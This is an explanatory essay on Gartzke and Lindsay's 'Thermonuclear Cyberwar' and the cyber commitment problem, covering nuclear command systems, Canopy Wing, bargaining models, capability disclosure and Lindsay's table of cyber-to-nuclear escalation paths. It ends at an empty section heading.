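# Gartzke and Lindsay's "Thermonuclear Cyberwar" and the cyber commitment problem

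## Nuclear command, deterrence and cyber operations before 2017

In 2017 the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay published "Thermonuclear Cyberwar" in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*. They argue that offensive cyber operations against the systems that control nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely in a crisis. Such operations involve covertly entering an adversary's computer systems to spy on, disrupt or deceive them. Nuclear deterrence needs capabilities that a state can show to its enemy, but a cyber attack generally works only until the enemy discovers it. Gartzke and Lindsay call this difficulty the cyber commitment problem.

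"Thermonuclear Cyberwar" combines Cold War thinking about deterrence with a later theory of why states fight. It relies on a poorly documented American programme of the 1980s as a historical precedent.

### The command system

Nuclear weapons deter only if leaders can order their use and the orders get through. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, command centres, links and procedures that makes this possible. The August 2016 working paper version of *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) divides NC3 into four segments. Satellites and radars watch for incoming missiles. Command centres collect the reports and give national leaders a place from which to order a launch. Bombers, land-based missiles and submarines carry out the order, and communication networks connect the other segments. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*,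 adds the research and procurement system behind the equipment, because it must also be monitored for tampering. According to Lindsay (2020), in *Digital Strangelove*, American NC3 is a patchwork of as many as 160 different systems.

Designers of NC3 must meet a requirement known as "always/never". The weapons must always be ready when a legitimate authority orders their use, and must never go off by accident or on anyone else's command. These goals conflict, because forces that can fire immediately are easier to fire by mistake, while locks and safeguards make forces easier for an enemy to destroy or cut off before they fire. Lindsay points out that deterrence needs both, since a weapon that may fail makes a poor threat, and an adversary has little reason to show restraint if the weapon may go off anyway. Governments have sometimes considered predelegation, which authorizes lower commanders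 in advance to launch under stated conditions. This protects the ability to retaliate if the leadership is lost, but weakens the "never" requirement.

American officials worried that nuclear command, control and communications were fragile well before they worried about hackers. In 1979 a task group of Strategic Air Command, which then ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles, reported that its warning and communications systems were vulnerable to jamming, sabotage and the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. Two years later a Pentagon study concluded that the United States could not be sure its leaders would survive a surprise attack and stay in touch with their forces. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, several times received false signs of a missile launch, some from faulty components and one from a training tape loaded into a live system.

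Gartzke and Lindsay collect these cases in the working paper and infer that what has happened by mistake could in principle be done deliberately. They add that NORAD caught its errors, and that a real attacker would first have to solve hard problems of intelligence, planning and concealment. The cases show that command systems fail, but they provide little evidence of how often a deliberate intruder would succeed.

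### Deterrence, second strike and counterforce

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by threatening it with harm it will not accept. Between nuclear powers, the threat rests on the second strike, which is the ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, note that nearly all analysts use this idea but have never agreed on how much retaliation is enough. They also cite Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, who warned that having the weapons was not enough. Retaliation also required other things, including bases, refuelling, attack routes and communications, and a failure in any one of them would prevent it. A country with all its missiles intact could therefore still be unable to retaliate if the order to fire never arrived.

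Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces or their command system rather than its cities. The most ambitious version aims to disarm the enemy completely. Damage limitation is the more modest aim of reducing the harm the enemy's forces could do if deterrence fails. Its rationale is that a government in a nuclear war would rather lose two cities than twenty. But the same capability looks to the other side like preparation for a first strike. It can create use-it-or-lose-it pressure, the incentive to launch early for fear that one's forces or command system will soon be disabled.

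Long and Green dispute the view, held by many scholars, that this problem largely went away once the superpowers put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers that an attacker could not reliably find. In the late 1960s and 1970s American submarines trailed Soviet missile submarines so persistently that at least three pairs collided in 1970 alone. In 1985 President Reagan ordered an urgent effort against Soviet mobile missiles. A declassified history of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, gives the standard as the ability to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any given date, and much of the record is still secret. Their evidence shows that the United States kept funding counterforce long after theorists had declared it hopeless. An attack on Soviet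 command would have suited that effort, because the United States would not have needed to find missiles that never received their orders.

### Chicken, and why states fight

If both sides have a second-strike capability, starting a nuclear war is suicidal, so a threat to start one should convince nobody. Cold War governments made such threats anyway. In a brinkmanship crisis, each side accepts a rising risk of nuclear war in the hope that the other will yield first.

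Theorists usually model this as the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose a driver gains 1 point for winning, loses 1 for swerving alone, loses 100 in a collision, and gains nothing if both swerve. Each driver's best choice then depends on how likely they think the other is to swerve, and driving straight on makes sense only if they are more than 99 per cent sure that the other will.

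The economist Thomas Schelling argued that leaders can make a nuclear threat credible without choosing war outright. They can take steps, such as raising alert levels, that make events more likely to slip out of anyone's control. In the working paper, Gartzke and Lindsay complain that this strategy, known as brinkmanship, requires leaders to act irrationally or at random, and that theorists have struggled with it since the start of the nuclear age. They do accept it as a description of the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Nobody in those crises doubted that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but they were uncertain which side would run the greater risk.

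"Thermonuclear Cyberwar" starts from a general theory of war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars begin when two states disagree about their relative strength and end when fighting brings them to agree. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon argued that because war destroys lives and wealth, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason states fail to reach it, he argued, is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to hide or exaggerate them to get better terms. Another is that a state may be unable to commit itself to keeping a bargain once its power has grown.

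A hypothetical example shows how hidden information can prevent a settlement. Two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Both believe that the stronger state has a 60 per cent chance of taking the whole territory. The stronger therefore expects 50 from fighting and the weaker 30, so any division that gives the stronger between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than war. Suppose the stronger state then secretly acquires an advantage that raises its chance to 90 per cent. It now expects 80 from war and will not accept less, but the weaker state still believes the old odds and will concede no more than 70. No settlement is acceptable to both, although neither has become more aggressive or less rational. If the stronger state could prove its advantage and still keep it, the weaker would concede more and a settlement would again be possible.

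On this view, deterrence succeeds when it convinces an adversary, before any fighting, of what the adversary would have learned by fighting. Gartzke and Lindsay emphasize this because it makes information as important to deterrence as destructive power.

### Canopy Wing and Perimeter

The nearest known precedent for a cyber attack on nuclear command is an American programme called Canopy Wing. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, report that the United States "allegedly" developed it in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command and control, including that of strategic nuclear forces. Their account and the fuller list in the 2016 working paper both rely on East German intelligence sources. The list comes from an East German officer who obtained classified documents, supposedly from someone inside NATO. The documents described blocking Soviet communications just before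 an attack, sending false orders to aircraft and submarines, and destroying command bunkers with precision weapons. Lindsay quotes Warsaw Pact officials who learned of the programme as saying that it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines".

Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone planned to use these measures alone. A blinded adversary would recover, assume that an attack was coming and hurry to ready its weapons, making much of the intelligence behind the operation worthless. The attacker would have only one chance, so it would have to combine the measures with a massive strike on the weapons themselves. They conclude that Canopy Wing was probably meant to support a NATO first strike and limit the damage from any surviving Soviet forces. They think it reasonable to assume that the United States has since added cyber operations to the same set of tools, which is a sensible guess.

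Washington had good reason to keep the programme secret, because the Soviets could apparently have repaired the weaknesses easily. Lindsay states as fact that they learned of it anyway, through a well-placed spy in NATO, and changed their communications protocols. Green and Long say only that the Soviets "may have" fixed the problem for their strategic forces in the mid-1980s. Two years earlier, Long and Green had relayed an account that seems to describe the same episode. In that account, American signals intelligence discovered a way to stop the Soviet high command's orders from reaching its missiles, submarines and aircraft. The Soviets closed the gap at some point, and the discovery led to a wider American search for similar weaknesses.

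So later accounts tell the story with more confidence, though the evidence has changed little. The working paper describes the details as "purported" and sketchy. East Germany's foreign intelligence service destroyed most of its archive as the state collapsed, and few outsiders can check what its former officers remember. The service certainly had agents with suitable access. James Hall, an American signals analyst in West Berlin, sold it documents on American plans for electronic warfare, and a court-martial sentenced him to 40 years in prison in 1989. His case makes the leak plausible but doesn't prove where these particular papers came from.

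The readers of the papers were also inclined to expect the worst. According to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of translated East German files, the KGB and its East German partner spent 1981 to 1989 building Project RYaN, a system to detect signs of a coming Western first strike. Soviet leaders feared "decapitation", a surprise attack that would kill or isolate them before they could respond.

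The Soviet Union responded to the same fear with Perimeter, a system for retaliating if the leadership was cut off, which entered service in 1985. Once leaders had switched it on in a crisis, a small crew in a protected bunker could act if sensors registered nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the General Staff was lost. The crew would launch rockets that, in flight, broadcast firing orders to the surviving forces. Perimeter made decapitation much less useful to an attacker, but the Soviet government kept it secret, and a retaliatory system cannot deter an enemy who does not know it exists. Most of what outsiders know about it came from former Soviet officers after the Cold War. Perimeter also made lost contact one of the conditions for launch, which is a drawback when someone may be trying to cut communications.

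### Two sceptics and an exception

Neither Gartzke nor Lindsay was an alarmist about cyber attacks before "Thermonuclear Cyberwar." In the early 2010s many writers expected such attacks to let weak states and terrorists cripple strong states. Gartzke opened "The Myth of Cyberwar" (2013) by setting out that view, quoting the political scientist Joseph Nye on the new vulnerabilities of large states. He objected that listing what hackers could break does not show what anyone would gain by breaking it. He argued that damage done through a network is often temporary, and that an attacker who cannot follow it up with soldiers or bombs gains little. He expected cyber operations to supplement ordinary military force and so to favor countries that already had strong militaries.

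Lindsay reached a similar conclusion in the same year from a single case, Stuxnet, which many commentators took as the start of a new kind of war. Stuxnet was malicious software, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. In "Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare", Lindsay stressed how hard the operation had been: two technically advanced states had needed long preparation to achieve a limited effect against a weaker one. According to the 2016 working paper, it took years of work and hundreds of millions of dollars, and engineers patched the flaws within weeks of the discovery. Stuxnet shows a willingness to break into sensitive foreign nuclear facilities, but its target was a fuel plant, and breaking into an enemy's launch system during a crisis would be a different undertaking.

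"Thermonuclear Cyberwar" (2017) keeps this scepticism but makes an exception for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). If cyber operations matter mainly through their effects on other kinds of power, those effects should be greatest where they involve the most destructive weapons. Gartzke and Lindsay write in the working paper that for NC3, "reality might be worse than the rhetoric".

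Gartzke and Lindsay wrote "Thermonuclear Cyberwar" for a workshop on the strategic use of offensive cyber operations, which the Stanford Cyber Policy Program held in March 2016. They thank William Perry, a former US secretary of defense, and Scott Sagan, a political scientist known for his work on nuclear accidents, among others, for comments. The Minerva Initiative, the Pentagon's programme for social science research, partly funded the work. They submitted the paper to the *Journal of Cybersecurity* on 18 August 2016, and also wrote a chapter on the same theme, "The Cyber Commitment Problem and the Destabilization of Nuclear Deterrence", for the book *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies*.

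## The 2017 argument: why secret cyber attacks undermine nuclear deterrence

The argument begins with the fact that a state loses little by showing its nuclear weapons to an enemy. Most weapons are worth less once the enemy understands them, because the enemy can disperse its forces or build countermeasures. This hardly applies to nuclear missiles, because defence against them is so poor. A government may know the number, range and home bases of its rival's missiles and still be unable to stop them all, and a single one could destroy its capital. In the working paper, Gartzke and Lindsay note that even the secretive Soviet Union paraded missiles through Red Square and tolerated satellites photographing its missile and submarine bases.

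Two governments that can see each other's nuclear capabilities will roughly agree on how a nuclear war would end. Gartzke and Lindsay draw on Blainey and Fearon's theory of war, in which such agreement makes a settlement easier to reach. They therefore credit the nuclear peace to clarity about capabilities as well as to fear. The historical record doesn't fully fit this explanation, since the Soviet government kept its Perimeter retaliation system secret.

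Offensive cyber operations, by contrast, usually stop working once the target learns of them, because it can patch the flaw or reconfigure its network. According to the working paper, previously unknown software flaws sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars on the grey market and are worth almost nothing once they become public. In the abstract of the published article, Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations are "better used than threatened", while the reverse holds for nuclear weapons.

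Suppose that in a nuclear crisis one state has secretly disabled part of its rival's NC3, so the rival can no longer see an attack coming or order a response. The attacker has less to fear from war and sees no need to back down. It cannot reveal what it has done, because the rival would repair the damage. The rival therefore keeps relying on a deterrent it no longer has, and takes risks it would refuse if it knew. Both sides stand firm, each with good reason given what it knows.

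Allies can make matters worse. Gartzke and Lindsay describe an ally that provokes its neighbours because it trusts a protector's nuclear guarantee and doesn't know that the guarantee is "full of holes". If the protector has the secret advantage instead, its allies may be frightened by risks it takes that look reckless to them, and act on their own.

### Why this is a commitment problem

The target's ignorance is an information problem that the attacker could solve by revealing the weakness. The attacker stays silent because the target cannot credibly promise to leave the weakness unfixed. This commitment problem arises before any bargain is made, whereas Fearon's concerned a state that might break a bargain after its power had grown.

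Gartzke and Lindsay illustrate this with Pearl Harbor. They argue that Japan did not warn the United States that it could attack the Pacific Fleet largely because the United States could not credibly promise not to act on the warning. The United States would have dispersed the fleet and prepared for war, making the attack much less effective. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the military commitment problem and regard cyber operations as an extreme case of it.

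Disclosure does less harm to other secret operations. President Nixon's undeclared bombing of Cambodia could still send a private signal, because finding out about the air raids did not stop them. A cyber threat detailed enough to be convincing gives the target the information it needs to stop the attack, while a vague one looks like a bluff. When American officials say that they will answer cyber attacks at a time and place of their choosing, Gartzke and Lindsay think the warning is credible because of other kinds of American power.

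### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers, not figures from Gartzke and Lindsay. Two nuclear states face each other in a game of Chicken. Each state's payoff is +10 if it prevails, -10 if it yields, and -100 if they go to war.

If the target thinks the attacker will yield with probability *p*, its expected payoff from standing firm is 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*). When *p* is above 90/110, or about 0.82, this is better than the −10 it gets from yielding. The target believes *p* is 0.9, so it stands firm.

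The attacker has disabled the target's NC3, so it now expects to lose only 5 in a war. It would lose 10 by yielding, so it will not yield, whatever the target does. War follows, and the attacker loses 5 while the target loses 100.

Disclosure could have prevented this, but only if the target could not repair the damage. The target would then have known that the attacker would not back down, and would have accepted a loss of 10 rather than 100. The attacker would have gained 10, so it too would have preferred disclosure. If the target could repair the damage, disclosure would return the attacker's expected loss in a war to 100 and waste its operation. The target might sincerely promise not to make repairs in return for being told, but the attacker knows that the target would do better to make them once it had been told.

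The result depends heavily on how thorough the attack is. If it cuts the attacker's loss from nuclear war only to 50, the attacker stands firm when it thinks the target will yield with probability above about 0.67, compared with 0.82 before the attack. The target can still deter it. The attacker will stand firm regardless only if it expects to lose less from a nuclear war than from backing down, and one surviving missile aimed at a large city would probably rule that out. The most extreme version of the argument therefore requires either an almost completely disarming attack or an attacker that wrongly believes it has carried one out.

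The target's trust in its own systems matters just as much. Suppose the target suspects that it has been hacked and that, if so, the attacker will never yield. A fairly modest suspicion would make it back down, which would prevent the war. With the numbers above, a little over 9 per cent is enough. If the target had started out 99 per cent sure that an attacker without such an advantage would yield, a suspicion of about 17 per cent would be needed.

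Gartzke and Lindsay recognize part of this. They expect nuclear states to realize that someone may have compromised their deterrents, and accept that this fear may make governments more careful. They reply that a state whose systems are compromised will typically still underestimate the problem. That seems likely, but the example suggests that the size of the underestimate matters a great deal, and they do not try to measure it.

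### Does the bargaining range close?

Lindsay made a stronger claim in 2019, that hidden cyber operations can "narrow or close" the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to war. He gave no numerical condition, but one follows from the standard bargaining model. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the attacker's estimate of its own chance of winning everything in dispute, and *p*<sub>T</sub> the target's estimate of that same chance. Let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>T</sub> be what each side expects war to cost it, as a share of the stake. The attacker will accept no less than *p*<sub>A</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and the target will concede no more than *p*<sub>T</sub> + *c*<sub>T</sub>. No settlement exists only if

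*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>T</sub> > *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>T</sub>.

The two estimates must differ by more than the combined costs of fighting. The earlier example of a territorial dispute meets this condition because the estimates differ by 0.3 and the combined costs are 0.2.

Nuclear war makes the condition much harder to meet. The gap between two probabilities can never exceed 1, while a nuclear war could easily cost a country more than anything it was disputing. A target that expects such a loss would rather concede everything in dispute than fight, however confident the attacker has become. The secret attack lowers the attacker's expected costs but not the target's, because the target does not know about it. The bargaining range could still close for rulers who think their own survival is at stake, because they might count the costs of war as a smaller share of what they stand to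 lose.

The Chicken version of the argument can hold even when a bargain acceptable to both sides exists. In the worked example, both sides would have done better if the target had yielded. The attacker would have gained 10 instead of losing 5, and the target would have lost 10 instead of 100. The target could have yielded at any point in the crisis, but it did not because it expected the attacker to give way first. The argument is therefore stronger as an account of brinkmanship, which is how Gartzke and Lindsay framed it in 2017, than as a claim that no acceptable bargain exists.

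### When the target finds out

Most earlier writers on cyber attacks and nuclear war worried about a target that notices the attack. The political scientist Stephen Cimbala, whom Gartzke and Lindsay quote, imagined a government that sees holes suddenly appear in its warning system and launches at once instead of waiting to be hit. This use-it-or-lose-it pressure affects only a target that knows something is wrong.

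Gartzke and Lindsay find Cimbala's scenario plausible but think an undetected attack is more dangerous. A government that discovers the damage learns that it is weaker than it thought, which gives it a reason to compromise. Lindsay later described launching under this pressure as "not strictly a rational move", because it invites further retaliation when negotiation has become more attractive. His reasoning assumes that yielding would end the danger, but a government convinced that it will be attacked whatever it does may see nothing to gain by waiting.

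The working paper sorts the possibilities by whether the attacker has compromised the target's NC3, whether the target detects a compromise, and whether it can mitigate one. These three yes-or-no conditions would give eight combinations, but a target cannot mitigate what it has not detected, which leaves six.

| | NC3 intact | NC3 compromised |
|---|---|---|
| **Target detects nothing** | Deterrence | War |
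| **Target detects a compromise but cannot mitigate it** | Bluff, or use-it-or-lose-it | Coercion, or use-it-or-lose-it |
| **Target detects a compromise and mitigates it** | Spiral | Spiral |

If NC3 is intact and the target detects no attack, both sides judge the balance correctly and deterrence holds. Gartzke and Lindsay expect this when the target's defences are good enough to discourage attacks, though they are less than optimistic, given Canopy Wing.

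If the attacker has compromised NC3 and the target has not noticed, the outcome listed in the table is "war", though the accompanying text describes only a heightened risk. This is the case in the worked example, and it creates a dilemma for a stronger state facing a small nuclear arsenal. A secret means of disabling that arsenal is very attractive because it could limit the damage from a nuclear war, but having it makes such a war more likely. Lindsay made the same point in 2020 about cyber capabilities that a state wants only in case deterrence fails. In the working paper, Gartzke and Lindsay note that nuclear crises are rare, and they think that cyber operations slightly raise a risk that is still minuscule.

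When the target detects a real compromise that it cannot mitigate in time, the attacker has a brief opportunity to coerce it. The attacker can point to the damage, demand concessions and back the demand with visible forces, such as units on alert. This creates another commitment problem, because the target can repudiate the bargain after it has repaired its systems. A target that is willing to gamble, or that cannot bear to lose what it has, may launch instead of conceding. Fear of such a launch gives the attacker a reason to strike first. Gartzke and Lindsay expect these pressures to be worst when the target has found only part of the damage and is counting on forces it has already lost.

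If NC3 is intact, any alarm that it has been compromised is false. The alarm may come from a fault in the target's monitoring or from an adversary trying to make the target paranoid. If the target believes that it cannot fix the supposed problem, the adversary can bluff and win concessions with an advantage it does not have. The bluff carries the same danger of provoking a launch.

If the target successfully mitigates the attack, the two sides again share a view of the balance of power, which should help stability. But the target has also learned that its opponent tried to disable its nuclear forces in a crisis. It will expect worse to come, and mistrust can keep building in what Gartzke and Lindsay call a spiral. A false alarm has much the same effect if the target believes it has mitigated a real attack, even though the opponent has done nothing.

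Intent is also hard to read, because spying on a network requires many of the same methods as preparing to disrupt it. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) describes how a state might strike first after mistaking intelligence gathering for preparation for an attack. It also cites studies based on observational data, surveys and simulations that find little correlation between cyber attacks and escalation, in peacetime or in war. These findings somewhat weaken the case for the gloomier outcomes when a target detects an attack. They are weaker evidence about nuclear crises, because there are few if any real cases to observe, and they do not apply to attacks that nobody notices.

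### Hidden submarines

Gartzke and Lindsay concede that nuclear forces are not completely transparent. Missile submarines and mobile land-based missiles depend on hiding. Mobility, missile defences and counterforce planning all make it harder to predict whether an attack would succeed.

Their argument can still hold despite this concession, because a state can hide where its submarines are while showing how many it has and what their missiles can do. Stefanick (2025), writing on anti-submarine warfare, notes that countries relying on such submarines must be confident that the submarines will survive and must convince their adversaries of this.

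The cyber commitment problem looks like a recent form of an older one. Green and Long explain that the United States kept its success in trailing Soviet missile submarines secret for fear that the Soviets would develop countermeasures. It therefore had a hidden advantage over part of an enemy's deterrent without any hacking. The superpowers did not go to war over this, but nuclear confrontations were too rare for that to be very reassuring.

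### Capabilities that survive disclosure

Gartzke and Lindsay also concede that some cyber operations would still work after the target learned of them. An attacker might have several ways in, or might have planted devices in hardware that engineers cannot quickly reach. The attacker could then reveal the operation and use it to bargain until the target finished repairs. A general reputation for skill may also deter adversaries. Gartzke and Lindsay think the United States probably gained a little from the exposure of Stuxnet and from Edward Snowden's leaks of NSA documents, although American officials had wanted neither.

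Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, give a fuller account of when states disclose secret capabilities. They argue that disclosure depends on whether the state has other ways of doing the same job and on how well the adversary could respond. In International Security's podcast episode *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long explained that a state can freely reveal a capability that it could replace and that the adversary would need years to counter. He said a unique capability that is easy to counter will stay "the deepest, darkest secret forever".

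Gartzke and Lindsay's main case is the American hunt for Soviet submarines. In the 1960s the United States kept its ability to find them secret, because it had few other sources of warning that the Soviets were preparing for a major war and expected them to fix the weakness easily if they learned of it. John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, gave the secret away. The Soviets built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines closer to home, where they could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of its ability to find the submarines, and this time its admirals discussed it openly in Congress because they had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quieter ones even if they knew they needed to.

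This disclosure took place in peacetime, as part of a long competition. Long thinks that revealing a capability in a crisis usually achieves less, because an adversary that backs down can repair its weaknesses and reopen the dispute two years later. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, is more positive about revealing capabilities in a crisis. Using formal models and historical cases, he identifies three situations in which a state might do so, including to reduce the risk in a brinkmanship contest. Revealing an attack on NC3 would help in this way only if the target could not make repairs before the crisis ended.

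A state may be able to reveal what a capability does without revealing how it works. In *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) reviews Green and Long's article and suggests that a state could advertise the ability to hit ships at a certain distance while keeping the technical data secret. The United States apparently did something similar with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. Green and Long report that it let the Soviets learn that stealth was real while feeding them false details, and that in 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth aircraft. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken studies other cases of deliberate disclosure, including the B-1 and B-2 bombers and a series of missile-defence experiments.

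All of these examples involve physical equipment, which an adversary cannot counter with a software patch. An attack on NC3 is likely to be hard for the attacker to replace and, in many cases, fairly easy for the target to counter by repairing the weakness it exploits, so on Green and Long's account a state should hide it. A vague announcement would not solve the problem. A government told only that its launch orders will not get through might well assume a bluff. If it took the warning seriously, it could start testing every link in its command system.

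## Lindsay's later work: which rivalries and which paths to war

The danger of a secret attack on nuclear command depends on which states are in the crisis. In the working paper, Gartzke and Lindsay expect the most trouble when a state with strong cyber forces faces a much weaker nuclear state, as with the United States against North Korea or Israel against Iran. They consider a strong and a middling power, such as the United States and China, the next most dangerous pair. They think deterrence is safest between two strong states, such as the United States and Russia, and slightly less safe between evenly matched weaker ones, such as India and Pakistan.

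In an uneven nuclear rivalry, the weaker state's small arsenal is a tempting target because the stronger state might hope to disable it completely. The stronger state also has a better opportunity to attack, because its hackers are more likely to get into the weaker state's command system and the weaker state is less likely to notice.

The United States would "almost certainly" prepare the same kind of attack against China, but China would have a reasonable chance of finding it. The main worry with rivals like these is therefore how a government reacts to discovering an intruder. China might also probe American systems, which would alarm American officials if they detected it.

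The ranking covers only the danger that cyber operations add. Gartzke and Lindsay set aside domestic politics and psychology. They also make what they call a strong assumption that, without cyber operations, an unequal nuclear balance would not matter because both sides would agree on what it was. They regard a crisis between India and Pakistan as dangerous for reasons that have little to do with hacking, including very short decision times and Pakistan's willingness to use nuclear weapons first.

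In his 2019 report, Lindsay rated the nine nuclear states and Iran by the risk each faced from its rivals. He put North Korea and Iran at high risk, the United States, Russia, China and Pakistan at moderate risk, and Britain, France, India and Israel at low risk. This moved Russia up to the same level as China. He reasoned that each of the three great powers, however well armed or defended, faces an adversary that is able to break in and may be motivated to do so. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its rating was a judgement about the future. Lindsay thought it was the state most likely to build them if the 2015 agreement limiting its nuclear programme collapsed.

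The evidence behind these ratings is thin. Lindsay assessed each state's offensive cyber skill himself. For defence, he used a 2017 index from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, which ranked North Korea 52nd in the world, Iran 59th and Pakistan 66th. The index is based on factors such as laws, institutions and international cooperation, which are weak evidence of whether an outsider could enter an isolated military network.

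Lindsay's later work still ranks unevenly matched rivals as the most dangerous. *Cyber Deception versus Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), a chapter in Gartzke and Lindsay's book *Elements of Deterrence*, again singles out the United States and North Korea as particularly worrisome. It ties the danger both to the two sides' cyber skills and to their nuclear forces, which the working paper had mostly assumed away. The book also treats the cyber commitment problem as one case of a wider conflict between the aims of deterrence. In a review of the book, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig gives the example of a visible show of force, which may help a state coerce its rivals but makes it harder to deceive them.

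### North Korea's arsenal and its 2022 law

North Korea is no longer as weak as it was when Gartzke and Lindsay made their ranking. They wrote in the working paper that it had about a dozen bombs and, for the time being, no meaningful way to deliver them. In 2019 Lindsay put the number at 10 to 20 warheads. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that by January 2025 it had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more. It has also tested solid-fuel missiles on mobile launchers, which need less preparation before firing.

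A larger and more mobile force gives an attacker less reason to believe that it has stopped every missile. By the 2017 argument, this should make American leaders less willing to stand firm because of a secret cyber advantage, and move the pair somewhat closer to the United States and China in the ranking.

In September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law requiring the country's nuclear forces to strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan made in advance, if a hostile attack endangers the system that controls them. The law also permits nuclear use when a nuclear or non-nuclear attack on the leadership or the nuclear command appears imminent.

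The law resembles the Soviet Perimeter system, except that North Korea made it public. If the threat is real, cutting Kim Jong Un off from his forces would not prevent a nuclear strike and might trigger one, so an attack on North Korean command would be a poor way to limit damage. Outsiders do not know whether North Korea would rely on predelegation or some automatic mechanism, either of which a thorough intruder might also disable, or whether it is bluffing.

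The law probably makes a hidden attack less tempting, but it also makes a discovered attack or a false alarm more dangerous. It does not mention cyber attacks, so commanders would have to decide during a crisis whether a failing network meant that someone was attacking the command system.

### Twenty-one paths

Most of Lindsay's 2019 report is about how cyber operations could lead to nuclear use. Lindsay lists 21 paths and sorts them by who decides to escalate and whether they do so in peacetime, in a crisis or during a war. He also judges how rational the decision would be and how plausible the path is. "Bounded" rationality in the table means leaders rely on mental shortcuts, act under emotional pressure or take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

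| Path | What happens | Who escalates | Rationality | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber commitment problem | The attacker cannot reveal its advantage, so the two sides disagree about who is stronger | Attacker | Full | Plausible |
| Counterforce overconfidence | The attacker overestimates what it has disabled | Attacker | Bounded | Possible |
| Cyber effectiveness window | The attacker hurries before wartime changes undo its work | Attacker | Perhaps full | Possible |
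| Bolt from the blue | The attacker launches a surprise nuclear strike in peacetime | Attacker | Bounded | Not plausible |
| Damage limitation window | A state strikes enemy nuclear forces while it still can | Either | Perhaps full | Plausible |
| Fog of cyberwar | Failing systems and bad data cause confusion and panic | Either | Bounded | Plausible |
| Cross-domain retaliation | A state answers a devastating cyber attack on civilian systems with nuclear weapons | Either | Bounded | Possible |
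| Accidental launch | A fault in the command system or the intruder's software triggers a launch | Either | Error | Low |
| Targeting error | A weapon hits the wrong place and widens a nuclear war | Either | Error | Low |
| Foiled prevention | The target finds sabotage of its weapons programme in peacetime and becomes bolder | Target | Bounded | Plausible |
| Foiled pre-emption | The target defeats an attack in a crisis and decides that war is coming anyway | Target | Bounded | Possible |
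| Cybersecurity dilemma | The target mistakes spying for preparation to attack | Target | Bounded | Possible |
| Conventional entanglement | The target fears for its nuclear forces when an enemy attacks shared networks | Target | Bounded | Possible |
| Use-it-or-lose-it window | The target launches before it loses control of its forces | Target | Bounded | Possible |
| Gambling for resurrection | A target that expects to lose a war uses a few nuclear weapons to force a settlement | Target | Bounded | Possible |
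| Misinterpreted warning | The target believes a false alarm | Target | Bounded | Possible |
| Prior capitulation | A target that backed down once enters the next crisis more determined | Target | Bounded | Possible |
| Mistaken attribution | The target retaliates against the wrong state | Target | Bounded | Not plausible |
| Unauthorized launch | An insider or a hacker with false credentials orders a launch | Third party | Error | Possible |
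| Confusion from cyberspace | Outside events online mislead leaders | Third party | Bounded | Possible |
| False flag operation | An outsider convinces one rival that the other is about to attack | Third party | Bounded | Low |

Lindsay calls the cyber commitment problem the most dangerous path to war because it is the only one that leads there through fully rational choices. On most of the other paths, a leader who calmly weighs gains and losses is likely to find a reason to stop, but in the commitment problem the leader has a secret advantage and may find a reason to continue.

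Lindsay rates this path as plausible but grants that others could dispute the rating, because a disarming attack on a well-protected command system would be very hard to carry out. Another reason for doubt is that a path careful leaders could follow is not necessarily the one real leaders are most likely to follow. If people in nuclear crises are often tired, frightened or misinformed, the less rational paths could account for more of the total risk.

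Lindsay is sceptical of several popular scenarios. Terrorists are unlikely to trick two nuclear powers into war, because few actors could degrade a nuclear command system and the victim would have strong reasons to identify the real attacker. A false alarm can start a war only if leaders feel they cannot wait for confirmation. He notes that command systems have produced hundreds if not thousands of false alarms without anyone deciding to launch, though he leaves open whether this reflects luck or good organization.

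Some paths to war develop slowly, over successive crises. A government that discovers a foreign power has been sabotaging its weapons programme learns that the foreign power fears its weapons but preferred a covert operation to an air strike. It may conclude that it can build them without being bombed. Lindsay finds this very plausible but only an indirect route to war. He considers sabotage more dangerous when the same tools could also stop missiles in wartime, and cites press reports that the United States may have interfered with North Korean missile tests.

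A state that discovers an attack on its nuclear command and backs down may also become harder to deter. It can repair its systems and enter the next crisis knowing that its rival may hack it again. If it still chooses confrontation, it must be willing to run very large risks. This argument assumes that the winner of the first crisis lets the loser keep its arsenal, which Lindsay calls a heroic assumption.

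The number of paths does not measure the risk, because the paths overlap and, Lindsay writes, one could multiply them indefinitely by considering each part of the command system separately. The ratings are his own qualitative judgements, without probabilities. He thinks all the scenarios are "very unlikely", like nuclear war in general, but argues that they deserve attention because even a small increase in the chance of nuclear war matters.

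### Overconfidence, spying and shared networks

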